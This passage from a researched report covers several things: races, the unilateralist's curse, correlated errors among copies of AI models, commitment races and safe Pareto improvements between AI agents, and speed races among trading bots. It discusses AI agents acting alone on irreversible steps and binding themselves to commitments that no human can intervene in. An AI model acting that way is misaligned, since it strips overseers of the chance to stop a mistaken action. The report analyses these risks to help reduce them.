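Transparency has more mixed effects. Abraham and colleagues consider it essential, because a country that can't verify its rival's restraint will suspect the rival of accelerating and has no way to punish a breach. Tan agrees that monitoring could reduce pressure early in a race by showing each side that the other is far from ready, but argues that near the end, a player that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first. Armstrong and colleagues find a similar danger. In their two-team example with *μ* and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster rises from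 50 to 67 percent if the teams know each other's capabilities and their own, because a leader with a close competitor cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

These results suggest that monitoring can give an agent a reason to hurry if it reveals a rival's progress, and a reason to stop if it proves that the rival has stopped. But getting that proof faster can backfire, because an agent then loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. If firms take three years on average to notice a stop, two willing firms can stop together. If they take one year, each would rather wait for confirmation, and in every equilibrium both race until disaster strikes. Stopping becomes possible again only when the average delay is below about seven months, which is short enough for a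 firm to stop first and expect a willing rival to follow in time.

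## The unilateralist's curse

In the races described so far, agents acted too early because of what a rival might do. A group can also act when it shouldn't even if its members trust each other and want the same thing. In the mid-nineteenth century, Australia had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin's rabbits as an example of a general problem, in which the most optimistic of several well-meaning agents decides for everyone because any one of them can act alone.

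### One yes is enough

The argument starts with a group of agents who can each take some action without the others' agreement. Each agent cares only about the common good, and acts if it thinks the action would do more good than harm. The action has the same value whoever takes it, and each agent estimates that value independently. An action that would do more harm than good still happens if at least one agent overestimates its value enough to think otherwise. This becomes more likely as the group grows, even though no agent is selfish and the estimates are right on average.

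In the formal model, the action's true value is *V*, and each agent sees *V* plus a random error. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the error is below *x*. If *V* is negative, an agent wrongly approves the action with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). With *N* agents, the probability that at least one does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Number of agents | Chance that a harmful action happens if each agent wrongly approves it 5% of the time |
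|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 20 | 64.2% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

*Horsepox synthesis* (Lewis, 2018) applies the argument to the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. It considers a group of 100 scientists, any one of whom might pursue research that ought to be left alone. If each had only a 1 percent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one would make it would be 63 percent.

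Good actions don't have this problem, because they go ahead unless every agent wrongly rejects them. The problem reverses when each agent can block an action instead of starting it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the other four think would help.

The unilateralist's curse can occur without rivalry or a deadline. These agents already share the prize and gain nothing by being first, so an agreement to share it would not restrain them. A promise to wait a month could end a preemption race, but here it would only postpone the mistake unless the agents used the month to improve their estimates.

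### What it means to be the only one in favor

Auctions produce a similar effect, which economists call the winner's curse. Suppose several companies bid for something that is worth the same to all of them, but none knows exactly how much. The company with the highest estimate wins, and it has probably overestimated. Rational bidders allow for this by bidding what they would expect the item to be worth if they knew they had won.

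Bostrom and colleagues recommend the same adjustment. An agent's decision to act makes a difference only when all the others hold back, so the agent should ask what the action would be worth if they had all decided against it. In their example, the true values of possible actions are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so are the errors in the agents' estimates. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

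We can check the threshold of 0.54 for two agents. Since errors are as large as the real differences in value, an agent whose estimate is 0.54 should expect a true value of half that, or 0.27. If it learned that the other agent's estimate was below the threshold, it should lower its expectation by another 0.27, to zero. Acting alone therefore stops being harmful on average at an estimate of 0.54.

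Under the unilateralist's curse, each agent should be more cautious when there are more agents, but in a preemption game, more agents make each one less cautious. In the model of Anderson and colleagues, for example, investors settle for less when they have more rivals. *Experimentation, Learning, and Preemption* (Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren, 2021) finds that competition also reduces experimentation when researchers don't know how their experiments will turn out.

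An agent that knows only that several others could act therefore can't tell whether to raise or lower its threshold for acting. It also needs to know whether it would lose anything if another agent acted first, and whether the others know something about the action that it doesn't. In many real races, both are true. A company that releases a risky product before its rivals benefits from being first, but it may have been first because it underestimated the risk.

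### "Someone will do it anyway"

Agents in a race often justify acting by saying that someone else will do it anyway. If the agents share a goal and it doesn't matter who acts or when, this is not a reason to act. If somebody else will act, the agent changes nothing by acting too. If nobody else will, their restraint suggests that the agent is wrong about the value of the action. The argument works only if a rival would take something the agent wants, or would do the same thing more dangerously.

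The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced both kinds of situation with the same secret. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were running similar experiments, but he told nobody, and others may have done the same. Then war broke out, and the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Rotblat told his colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and colleagues, set off Britain's bomb project. The rivalry gave him a new and real reason to act, but that reason depended on an estimate of the German threat that turned out to be too high. He left the Manhattan Project after recognizing this and concluding that he had also underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

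How much an agent can learn from the others' inaction depends on whether they have had time to decide. Suppose an action is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each of five agents has a test that is right 75 percent of the time. The tests' errors are independent, and an agent acts as soon as it gets a favorable result. One agent gets a favorable result and sees that none of the others has acted yet.

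| Chance that each of the other four has finished its test | Chance that the action is good |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 100% | 4% |

The others' inaction is not evidence of anything if none of them has finished, but if all of them have, it means four unfavorable results against one favorable one, and the agent should hold back. An agent that hurries to act before its rivals is usually closer to the top row of this table. It loses whatever its own research would have shown, as well as a warning that it may be too optimistic, which it could have had just by waiting.

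### When a rival's persistence misleads

Seeing a rival carry on can also mislead an agent. In *Competitive experimentation with private information*, Moscarini and Squintani (2010) model two firms racing to make the same discovery, with the whole prize going to the first to succeed. Each firm pays to stay in the race. Each starts with a private hint about how promising the project is, and after that sees only whether the other is still trying. Both grow more pessimistic as time passes without a discovery.

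Each firm is somewhat reassured while the other stays, because a rival with a very discouraging hint would have quit already. When one firm quits, the other can work out how weak the quitter's hint was, and may then quit immediately, regretting that it didn't leave earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse. A firm can also regret quitting too soon if it sees its rival, which now knows both hints, carry on.

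They suggest that outsiders could detect the survivor's curse when firms with very different costs abandon a project at nearly the same time. They mention the "fifth generation" computer projects of the 1980s as an example of teams giving up on a shared line of research. Programs in Japan, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe had all ended by the early 1990s. The example is only suggestive, because everyone could see that the few machines these programs built had failed commercially.

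The survivor's curse makes firms stop too late rather than rush, but it is still a reason to distrust a common argument for joining a race, which is that a project must be worthwhile if a capable rival is pursuing it. The rival may be continuing partly because it sees others doing so.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. An agent that wants to serve the common good should become less willing to start or block something alone. The reduction should be large enough that the curse would be expected to disappear if every agent did the same. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to follow the principle.

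**Agents can share their evidence and reasoning**, which may lead them to agree. But they may not know who the other agents are, and even well-informed people often disagree. Sometimes sharing is itself the dangerous step, as when scientists must decide whether to reveal how to make a virus more infectious.

**Agents can correct their own estimates** without communicating, by raising their thresholds as in the example above. Each has to know roughly how many others there are and how reliable their judgments are. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, that agents can also act on only a random share of their favorable results. In the example with the 75 percent test, if a good action is worth 1 to the group and a harmful one is worth -1, five agents should each act on 43 percent of favorable results, and twenty agents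 on 11 percent.

**Agents can keep their opinions but let the group decide.** Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought." The group could obey existing laws or hold a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, each agent could imagine one and act only if it expects the majority would approve. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias toward action. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the work.

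The next table compares these options for the five agents with the 75 percent test.

| Rule | Average value to the group |
|---|---|
| Anyone with a favorable result acts | 0.12 |
| Each acts on 43% of favorable results | 0.21 |
| One chosen agent decides | 0.25 |
| The majority decides | 0.40 |
| Everyone knows the truth | 0.50 |

The group does better by relying on one of its five tests than by letting any agent act alone. A vote does better still because it uses all five. Requiring unanimity would make the group too cautious. If each agent rejects 5 percent of good actions, five agents with vetoes would block 22.6 percent of them.

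The 2013 paper also cites a result by the Oxford philosopher Stuart Armstrong. If identical agents share a goal and cannot communicate, a strategy that is best for the group when everyone uses it is also an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. In a preemption game, however, each rival may gain by breaking an agreement to wait, even if waiting would benefit both. Rivals therefore need a way to enforce a good rule as well as find one.

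### Does the curse need a cure?

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts that it matters in most situations, because institutions already manage the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug in a computer search that also flags possible side effects should still pass it on to the next stage. Any of many competing researchers could mistakenly pass on a harmful drug, but later stages exist to find such dangers. The argument assumes that one person's approval is enough for the action to go ahead, which is false in this case. It is also false for an AI agent that proposes a trade to a careful human reviewer, but not for one that can execute the trade itself.

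Markets even benefit from the curse, since they rely on entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think are worthless. Most of these ideas fail, but society gains from the ones that succeed. Armstrong thinks the curse deserves attention in three areas: small chances of extreme harm, activities that governments regulate poorly, and new technologies. He thinks future AI falls into all three.

Another objection is that people who defied the majority have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues admit it is unclear whether the principle would have improved history. In 2013 they called it embarrassing that their principle could imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access to the papers presumably wanted them kept secret, so Ellsberg would not have leaked them if he had followed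 the result of an imagined vote among those colleagues.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and others to the list. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already restrain people enough, and that a general rule of conformity would be another obstacle to progress. It concludes that anyone who opposes an action should argue about its specific harms.

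Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. They also say the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. If so, removing the curse alone could make things worse. They think this deference has weakened in science, which now rewards people for being original and first.

Some of the examples don't fit the model either. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that Galileo and the Church did not share a view of the common good, and neither did Ellsberg and the officials who kept the secret. The post also lists Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, but he is famous for holding back. The examples also differ in whether others could correct a mistake. Astronomers could have tested Galileo's theory and dropped it if it was wrong, but nobody could remove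 Austin's rabbits once they had spread. The historical record therefore supports letting people disagree in public more strongly than letting them take irreversible steps alone.

A vote among those able to act may leave out millions of people whom the action would affect, as well as agents who judged the action harmful early on and so never developed the ability to do it. The 2013 paper adds that the principle could help harmful groups. For example, if each boss in a criminal cartel can break it up by leaving, the public is better off when the bosses don't defer to each other.

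### When the agents are copies

The calculations so far assume that agents make independent mistakes. Copies of one AI model share their training and therefore many of their errors. If twenty copies always reached the same verdict, they would carry out a harmful action no more often than a single copy would, but a vote among them would be no more accurate than one copy's verdict.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both accept the same false claim. If each has an error rate of *p* and their errors have a correlation of *r*, it is

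*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

If two agents each have an error rate of 5 percent and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, both are wrong in 4.5 percent of cases. At least one is wrong in 5.5 percent of cases, compared with 9.8 percent if their errors were independent. The following table covers larger groups, on the assumption that all the agents give the same verdict in a share *r* of cases and judge independently in the rest.

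| Correlation | At least one of 5 wrongly approves | At least one of 20 wrongly approves | Majority of 5 wrongly approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6% | 64.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 15.6% | 40.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.9 | 6.8% | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

As the correlation rises, the curse fades, but so does the protection that voting gives.

Measured correlations between language models' errors are high. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 fairly small models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up. Across questions, errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers from one model were equivalent to only about 1.1 independent ones. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from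 three leading companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Using models from several developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The majority answer matched the most common human answer 72 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have matched it about 94 percent of the time. The best single model did as well as the whole panel. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and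 found that the more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors.

A high correlation across questions does not rule out the curse on a particular question. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that, after accounting for a model's average error on a question, the remaining differences between its answers were unrelated. Suppose a model wrongly approves 5 percent of harmful actions. If it always approves the same 5 percent and rejects the rest, extra copies add no danger. But if it has a 5 percent chance of approving any harmful action each time it evaluates one, twenty copies will carry out 64.2 percent of them. Copies are therefore most exposed to the curse in borderline cases, where the same model sometimes approves an action and sometimes rejects it. Copies that see different information will also disagree more often.

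A shared flaw also changes how harm is distributed when each copy acts in a different place. If twenty copies each have a 5 percent chance of making a harmful choice, the average number of harmful choices is one, whether or not their errors are correlated. When errors are independent, the failures are usually scattered. If the copies always make the same choice, all twenty fail together one time in twenty, and none fail the rest of the time.

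A copy that approves an action has good reason to think that another copy would take it anyway. At a correlation of 0.9, if one copy wrongly approves an action, another copy given the same case has about a 90 percent chance of wrongly approving it too. Their agreement adds almost no evidence that the action is good. It doesn't show that restraint is pointless either, because a developer who trains the model to hold back changes all the copies at once.

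Discussion between copies of one model does little to correct the mistakes they share. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, three rounds of debate removed 93 percent of the disagreement within teams but left the shared error unchanged. Models may also agree just because others do. ScienceAlert describes an experiment in which agents chose between two arbitrary options after seeing what the others had chosen, and most models tended to follow the majority without being told to. Agents voting on an irreversible action should therefore each record a verdict before seeing the others' verdicts. If they are all copies of one model, a check by a person or a test that doesn't depend on the model will usually help more than another vote.

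## Races to commit first

An agent can also gain by binding itself to a course of action before a rival does. The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses the payoffs of this game.

| Payoff to a driver | Rival swerves | Rival dares |
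|---|---|---|
| Driver swerves | 3 | 1 |
| Driver dares | 5 | −9 |

If the rival dares with probability *p*, daring is worth 5 − 14*p* and swerving is worth 3 − 2*p*. A driver should therefore dare only if it thinks the probability that its rival will dare is below one-sixth. An agent in Chicken that expects its rival to dare should swerve, whereas in the free-test example an agent rushed because it expected its rival to rush.

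A driver can win by convincing its rival that it won't swerve. If it visibly throws its steering wheel out of the window, the rival gets 1 by swerving and −9 by driving on, so the rival swerves and the first driver gets 5. But if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, neither can swerve and both get −9. The crash becomes unavoidable when they commit, well before it happens.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) suggests that the most common way to commit is to take an action that is hard to reverse. For example, if a firm builds a plant big enough to supply a whole market, its competitor must then decide whether to enter at a loss.

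### Committing before thinking

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that advanced AI systems could end up in a commitment race, in which each wants to bind itself as early as possible. The argument starts with agents that care only about the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if it expects resisting to turn out worse, even if the other side created the danger on purpose. It also makes threats when it expects the victim to give in without retaliating.

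The next premise is that these agents learn about each other by observation or prediction. An agent that learns of a rival's commitment before making its own will adapt to it. That agent therefore comes second, regardless of which agent commits earlier in time.

An agent that keeps thinking about its rival may work out that the rival has already committed, and then it will give way. So it has a reason to commit before thinking much. Kokotajlo accepts that agents also want to learn more before doing anything drastic, but expects the race to make them commit much sooner than would otherwise be best.

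A driver whose rival has already thrown out its wheel is better off knowing, because it can then swerve and get 1 rather than −9. Looking first does harm only if the rival can predict that the driver will look and give way. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin) describes such a case, with slightly different payoffs. A predictor that knows in advance how Alice will respond decides whether to dare, and Alice sees its decision before making her own. The predictor dares if she would swerve on seeing it dare, and she gets −1. If she would dare whatever she saw, it swerves and she gets 0.

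Alice does better by binding herself to ignore what she sees, even though she has no deadline and looking takes no effort. The quality of her choice depends on how well she guesses whom she is facing. Suppose that some predictors are "crazy" and dare no matter what she would do, and that her payoff from a crash is −10. If the chance of meeting a crazy predictor is *p*, committing to dare has an expected payoff of −10*p*, while staying ready to swerve has a payoff of −1. She should commit only if *p* is below 10 percent. With more thought she might have realized that crazy predictors exist, but the race gave her a reason to commit before thinking it through.

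In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two AI systems each commit early to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. They define fairness differently, and when they meet years later they go to war. Agents can clash this way even if each demands only what it considers fair. Suppose two agents must divide ten hours of computing time, and one can use all ten hours but the other can use only five. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each agent five hours. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could use, which is 6.7 hours for the first and 3.3 for the second. If the first agent has committed to Kalai-Smorodinsky and the second to Nash, they demand 11.7 hours in total.

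If two drivers both hold off and then agree to swerve, each gets 3. If only one commits early, it gets 5 and the other gets 1, and if both do, each gets −9. The race to commit is thus another game of Chicken with the same payoffs, and a driver should commit early only if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is below one in six, or about 17 percent. Two drivers that each put the chance at 10 percent would both commit and crash. But a driver convinced by Kokotajlo's argument would expect its rival to commit early, and should therefore hold back. A worse crash also encourages restraint, since the cutoff would fall to 2 percent if a crash gave each driver −99 instead of −9. The danger comes mainly from agents that are too confident that others will yield.

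### What the rival can see

A commitment can influence others only if they know about it. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to bind themselves more credibly than people can, because they could alter their own code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand such decisions to AI agents. Doing so would also remove the person most likely to stop a mistaken commitment. Credibility can also help criminals. Ransomware, for instance, works better if victims are sure that paying will restore their data.

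Two agents can collide only if both commit before either learns of the other's commitment. Suppose each plans to commit at a random moment in the same 100 minutes, and drops the plan if it learns the other has already committed. They have a 2 percent chance of colliding if the news takes one minute to arrive, and a 19 percent chance if it takes ten. Faster and more reliable ways to announce commitments would prevent some collisions, but would also make it more tempting to go first.

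An agent might instead refuse to look at what its rival has committed to, so that the rival gains nothing by committing. DiGiovanni (2023) points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that the danger remains. If neither agent lets its choice depend on the other's demand, they are playing ordinary Chicken again, and each will dare if it is confident that the other will swerve.

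### Refusing to give in

Kokotajlo's agents are easy to exploit because they always yield to a credible threat. An agent could instead commit to a fair demand and refuse unfair ones just often enough that a rival does better by asking for a fair share. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 and one considers 5 each fair. If the rival demands 8, that agent accepts with a probability slightly below 5/8. The rival's expected share is then slightly less than 5, so it would do better to ask for 5.

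This works against a rival that adjusts its demand to the agent's policy. DiGiovanni objects that the rival may have committed already, or may refuse to adjust for the same reason that the agent refuses. Against a rival that will demand 8 regardless, the agent gets about 1.25 on average, instead of the 2 it would get by accepting. The policy also needs nearly everyone to agree on what is fair. DiGiovanni doubts that capable agents will all reason alike about bargaining. The best way to bargain depends on which rivals an agent expects to meet, and agents with different histories will expect different rivals.

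The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to handle disagreements about fairness. Each agent starts with the division it considers fair, then lists fallback offers that are slightly worse for the other side and even worse for itself, until the two lists share an offer. Neither agent gains by claiming a more selfish idea of fairness, and they avoid a conflict. DiGiovanni replies that an agent might refuse to take part because it expects its rival to give in anyway, and thinks the rival may demand more if the procedure rules out a damaging conflict.

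DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more agents will accept a fair demand than a harsh one. Kokotajlo grants that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but thinks that AI systems may have less reason to protect a reputation and may be harder to retaliate against. Both views rest on argument, because nobody has yet observed advanced AI systems in such a race.

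### Leaving a commitment open to revision

Alice could reduce the risk of a hasty commitment by allowing herself to revise it. Macé and colleagues propose that when an agent thinks of a possibility it had missed, it should ask what probability it ought to have given that possibility at the start, and then follow the plan it would have chosen with that probability in mind. If Alice commits to daring and then sees the predictor dare, she may realize only then that it could be crazy. If she decides she should have put the chance above 10 percent, she swerves.

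But a normal predictor can exploit this. It knows that if it dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it dares, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both follow the best plan by its current understanding and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer to leave the commitment open to revision, which seems right in their example because Alice loses 1 if she is exploited and 10 if she crashes. Revising a commitment because of a new possibility is also different from dropping it whenever a rival resists, which would make the commitment ineffective.

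### Programs that read each other

Commitments can also prevent races if each agent makes its commitment conditional on the other's. Game theorists study this with program games, in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) quotes a classic program by R. Preston McAfee for the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program.

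The same method would work in the free-test example with a private loss of 5, where both agents rush and get 2 each instead of 3. Suppose each agent submits a program that waits if the other program is identical and otherwise rushes. If one agent switched to a program that always rushes, the other's program would rush too, and the agent that switched would get 2 instead of 3, so both wait.

This works only if each side can read the other's program and be sure it is the one that will run. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. Requiring identical programs is also fragile, because a trivial difference would end the cooperation. Researchers have designed more flexible programs that check for evidence that the other program will cooperate.

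A harder problem arises when the players want different outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need a way to rely on each other. In Chicken, each wants the other to swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld explain that commitments can make many outcomes stable, including any efficient one that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself, but the players still have to agree on one.

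DiGiovanni and colleagues show how programs that can read each other may still fail to agree. In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and a third is worth 1 to each. If they choose different slots, nobody gets anything. Each side may believe that the other's program will insist on its own favorite slot unless it faces a program that never yields. So both sides submit programs that never yield, and the meeting doesn't happen.

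### Making a collision less costly

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are agreements that are certain to leave every player at least as well off, however the players would have bargained without them.

In their example, two countries want the same desert and each appoints a representative to decide what to do. If both send armies to claim it, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, and if neither does, each gets 1. The countries could instead tell their representatives to make claims without armies, and to treat conflicting claims as if they were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. But when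 both claim the desert, there is no war, and each country gets 1 instead of −3.

If each representative would have claimed the desert with probability 1/4, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium, this agreement raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know that probability, because the agreement helps whenever there would have been a war and does no harm otherwise. Each country's instruction must be conditional on the other's, or one of them could send an army against an unarmed rival.

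Sauerberg and Oesterheld apply the idea to a version of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver a payoff of 8 and the second a payoff of 0. The drivers agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, reveal their choices at the same time, and then carry out the actions and payments they fixed in advance for that result.

| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
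|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

When only the first driver dares, for example, the second concedes and the first pays the second 3 of the 8. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so a driver should still dare only if the probability that the rival dares is less than one-sixth. The agreement still allows crashes, to keep daring risky. If both drivers write "dare", a joint lottery makes them actually crash with probability 5/12, and otherwise both swerve.

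Removing the crash altogether could lead both drivers to dare. DiGiovanni and colleagues design programs that first work out whether their usual strategies would collide, and if so switch to a better outcome that both find acceptable. Under certain assumptions, players will choose programs that guarantee each of them no less than its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. That minimum is 1 in the meeting example, instead of the 0 from a collision, and it would be 1 in Chicken, instead of −9. But if drivers knew that a crash would give them 1, daring would be worth 5 − 4*p* and swerving 3 − 2*p*, where *p* is the chance that the rival dares. Each would then dare unless it was certain that its rival would, and both would get 1 instead of the 3 they could have had by swerving. To rule out such reactions, DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that a player's willingness to renegotiate does not make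 its rivals treat it worse.

The other SPIs also depend on assumptions. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. People might play them differently if the labels on the options affect what seems natural. The players also need a way to enforce the agreement. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies SPIs built on promises that others can check only afterward, which may be easier to arrange than letting a rival read one's code.

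Players may also disagree about which SPI to adopt, because SPIs differ in how much they favor each side. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by guaranteeing each side a minimum payoff, but they show that players can still fail to agree on anything better.

All these agreements have to be made before the commitments they are meant to make safe. Oesterheld and Conitzer generally have to assume that the representatives cannot make further commitments, and a driver that has already thrown out its steering wheel has nothing left to renegotiate. An agent that commits in haste may therefore lose both the chance to think and the chance to make a collision less harmful. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) sets out a plan for testing whether current AI models behave or reason in ways that would rule out such agreements.

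## Trading algorithms that compete on speed

For decades, trading firms have used computer programs much simpler than today's AI agents to buy and sell on financial exchanges without waiting for a person. These programs compete on speed because the first order to arrive often gets the deal. The exchanges' records show who won, how fast and for how much.

### How a speed race works

Suppose shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index trade in New York, where one firm offers to sell them at $100.01. In Chicago, the price of futures contracts on the same index jumps, which makes each share worth $100.06. The offer is now out of date, or stale, so the firm sends a message to cancel it. Other firms see the same jump and send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time. If it handles a rival's order before the cancellation, the rival gains 5 cents a share and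 the firm loses 5 cents.

Traders call this latency arbitrage, because the profit comes from a delay, or latency, in updating a price. If six firms are equally fast, the one with the stale offer loses the race five times out of six. To cover these losses, it widens the gap between its buying and selling prices, and ordinary investors pay for that gap.

Trading firms spend heavily on tiny advantages in speed. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) describes a private cable that cost $300 million and cut the time a message takes between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examines price gaps between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the index. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each gap stayed the same. Faster machines helped a firm capture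 that profit without increasing it, so, as with rent equalization, firms used up the gain by spending on speed.

Ordinary market data leave out orders that arrived too late, so they can't show how common these races are. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message that firms exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including the notices sent to firms that lost. The average stock in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up 22 percent of trading volume in these stocks, and six firms won 82 percent of the races.

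The average race was worth only about £2. In about 20 percent of races, the winning trade was showing a loss one second later. A strategy that loses one time in five can still be a good bet, so these losses don't prove bad judgment. For comparison, Aquilina and colleagues mention that the head of Virtu, a high-speed trading firm, said 51 to 52 percent of its trades make money. To show that racing made the decisions worse, researchers would need to know how the same firms would have traded without rivals.

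### Bidding to be first

On a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers, traders can pay to have their transactions processed first. The ledger grows in batches of transactions called blocks, and the computer that assembles a block usually puts the transactions offering the highest fees at the top. In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) recorded trading bots on the Ethereum blockchain bidding against each other for the top places.

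In November 2018, two bots competed to accept an offer to buy an obscure token at about ten times its market price, probably the result of a typing error. Whoever sold first would make about $267. The bots sent 85 bids between them in under 14 seconds, starting with one that would have cost about $1. The block included the bids standing after about five seconds, and the winner paid about $5. The bots had not detected this and kept bidding, until one was offering a fee of about $295 and the other about $340, assuming its trade needed as much computing as the winner's.

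Those last bids exceeded the value of the prize, but they were not necessarily mistakes. The loser also pays, because its failed transaction still uses some computing, in this case about 30 percent as much as a successful one. A bot that lost with a bid of $300 would pay about $90 and get nothing. If it could win by bidding $301, it would lose only $34. On these figures, until bids reach about $380, a bot does better to outbid its rival than to give up. Each step is sensible once the contest has started, even though both bots would have been better off stopping much earlier.

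The median winner in Daian and colleagues' data kept 65 percent of the revenue from a trading opportunity, mainly because most opportunities attracted only one bot. Even when bots competed, the winners kept most of the revenue on average. The researchers suspected that the bots had learned to hold back without any agreement.

### Acting before there is anything to take

Many traders have since moved to faster networks built on top of Ethereum, such as Base and Optimism. These networks produce a block about every two seconds, charge very low fees and keep pending transactions private. A bot that waits until it sees an opportunity may therefore be too late. *When Priority Fails*, a 2025 study of five such networks, finds that bots rarely pay for priority there, and that on the fastest networks they now compete on speed.

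*Timing Games* (Mazorra, Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) models what bots do when they can't see an opportunity. Suppose an opportunity worth $1 appears at a random moment within a short interval, and nobody can see it until the interval ends. Each attempt to take it costs 37 cents, and the first attempt after it appears wins. A lone bot should make one attempt at the end of the interval, when the opportunity is sure to be there, for a profit of 63 cents.

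With two bots, each risks the other acting just before it. In equilibrium, each makes one attempt at a random moment, on average 63 percent of the way through the interval. Sometimes both act before the opportunity has appeared, so together they catch it only 74 percent of the time. They also spend 74 cents on attempts, so neither makes any profit. Here rivalry lowers decision quality because the bots act when the opportunity is less likely to have appeared.

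The bots make more attempts when each attempt costs less. Mazorra and colleagues show that if an attempt costs 1 cent, the bots will make between 99 and 100 attempts in total, on average, to win a prize that one well-timed attempt could have taken.

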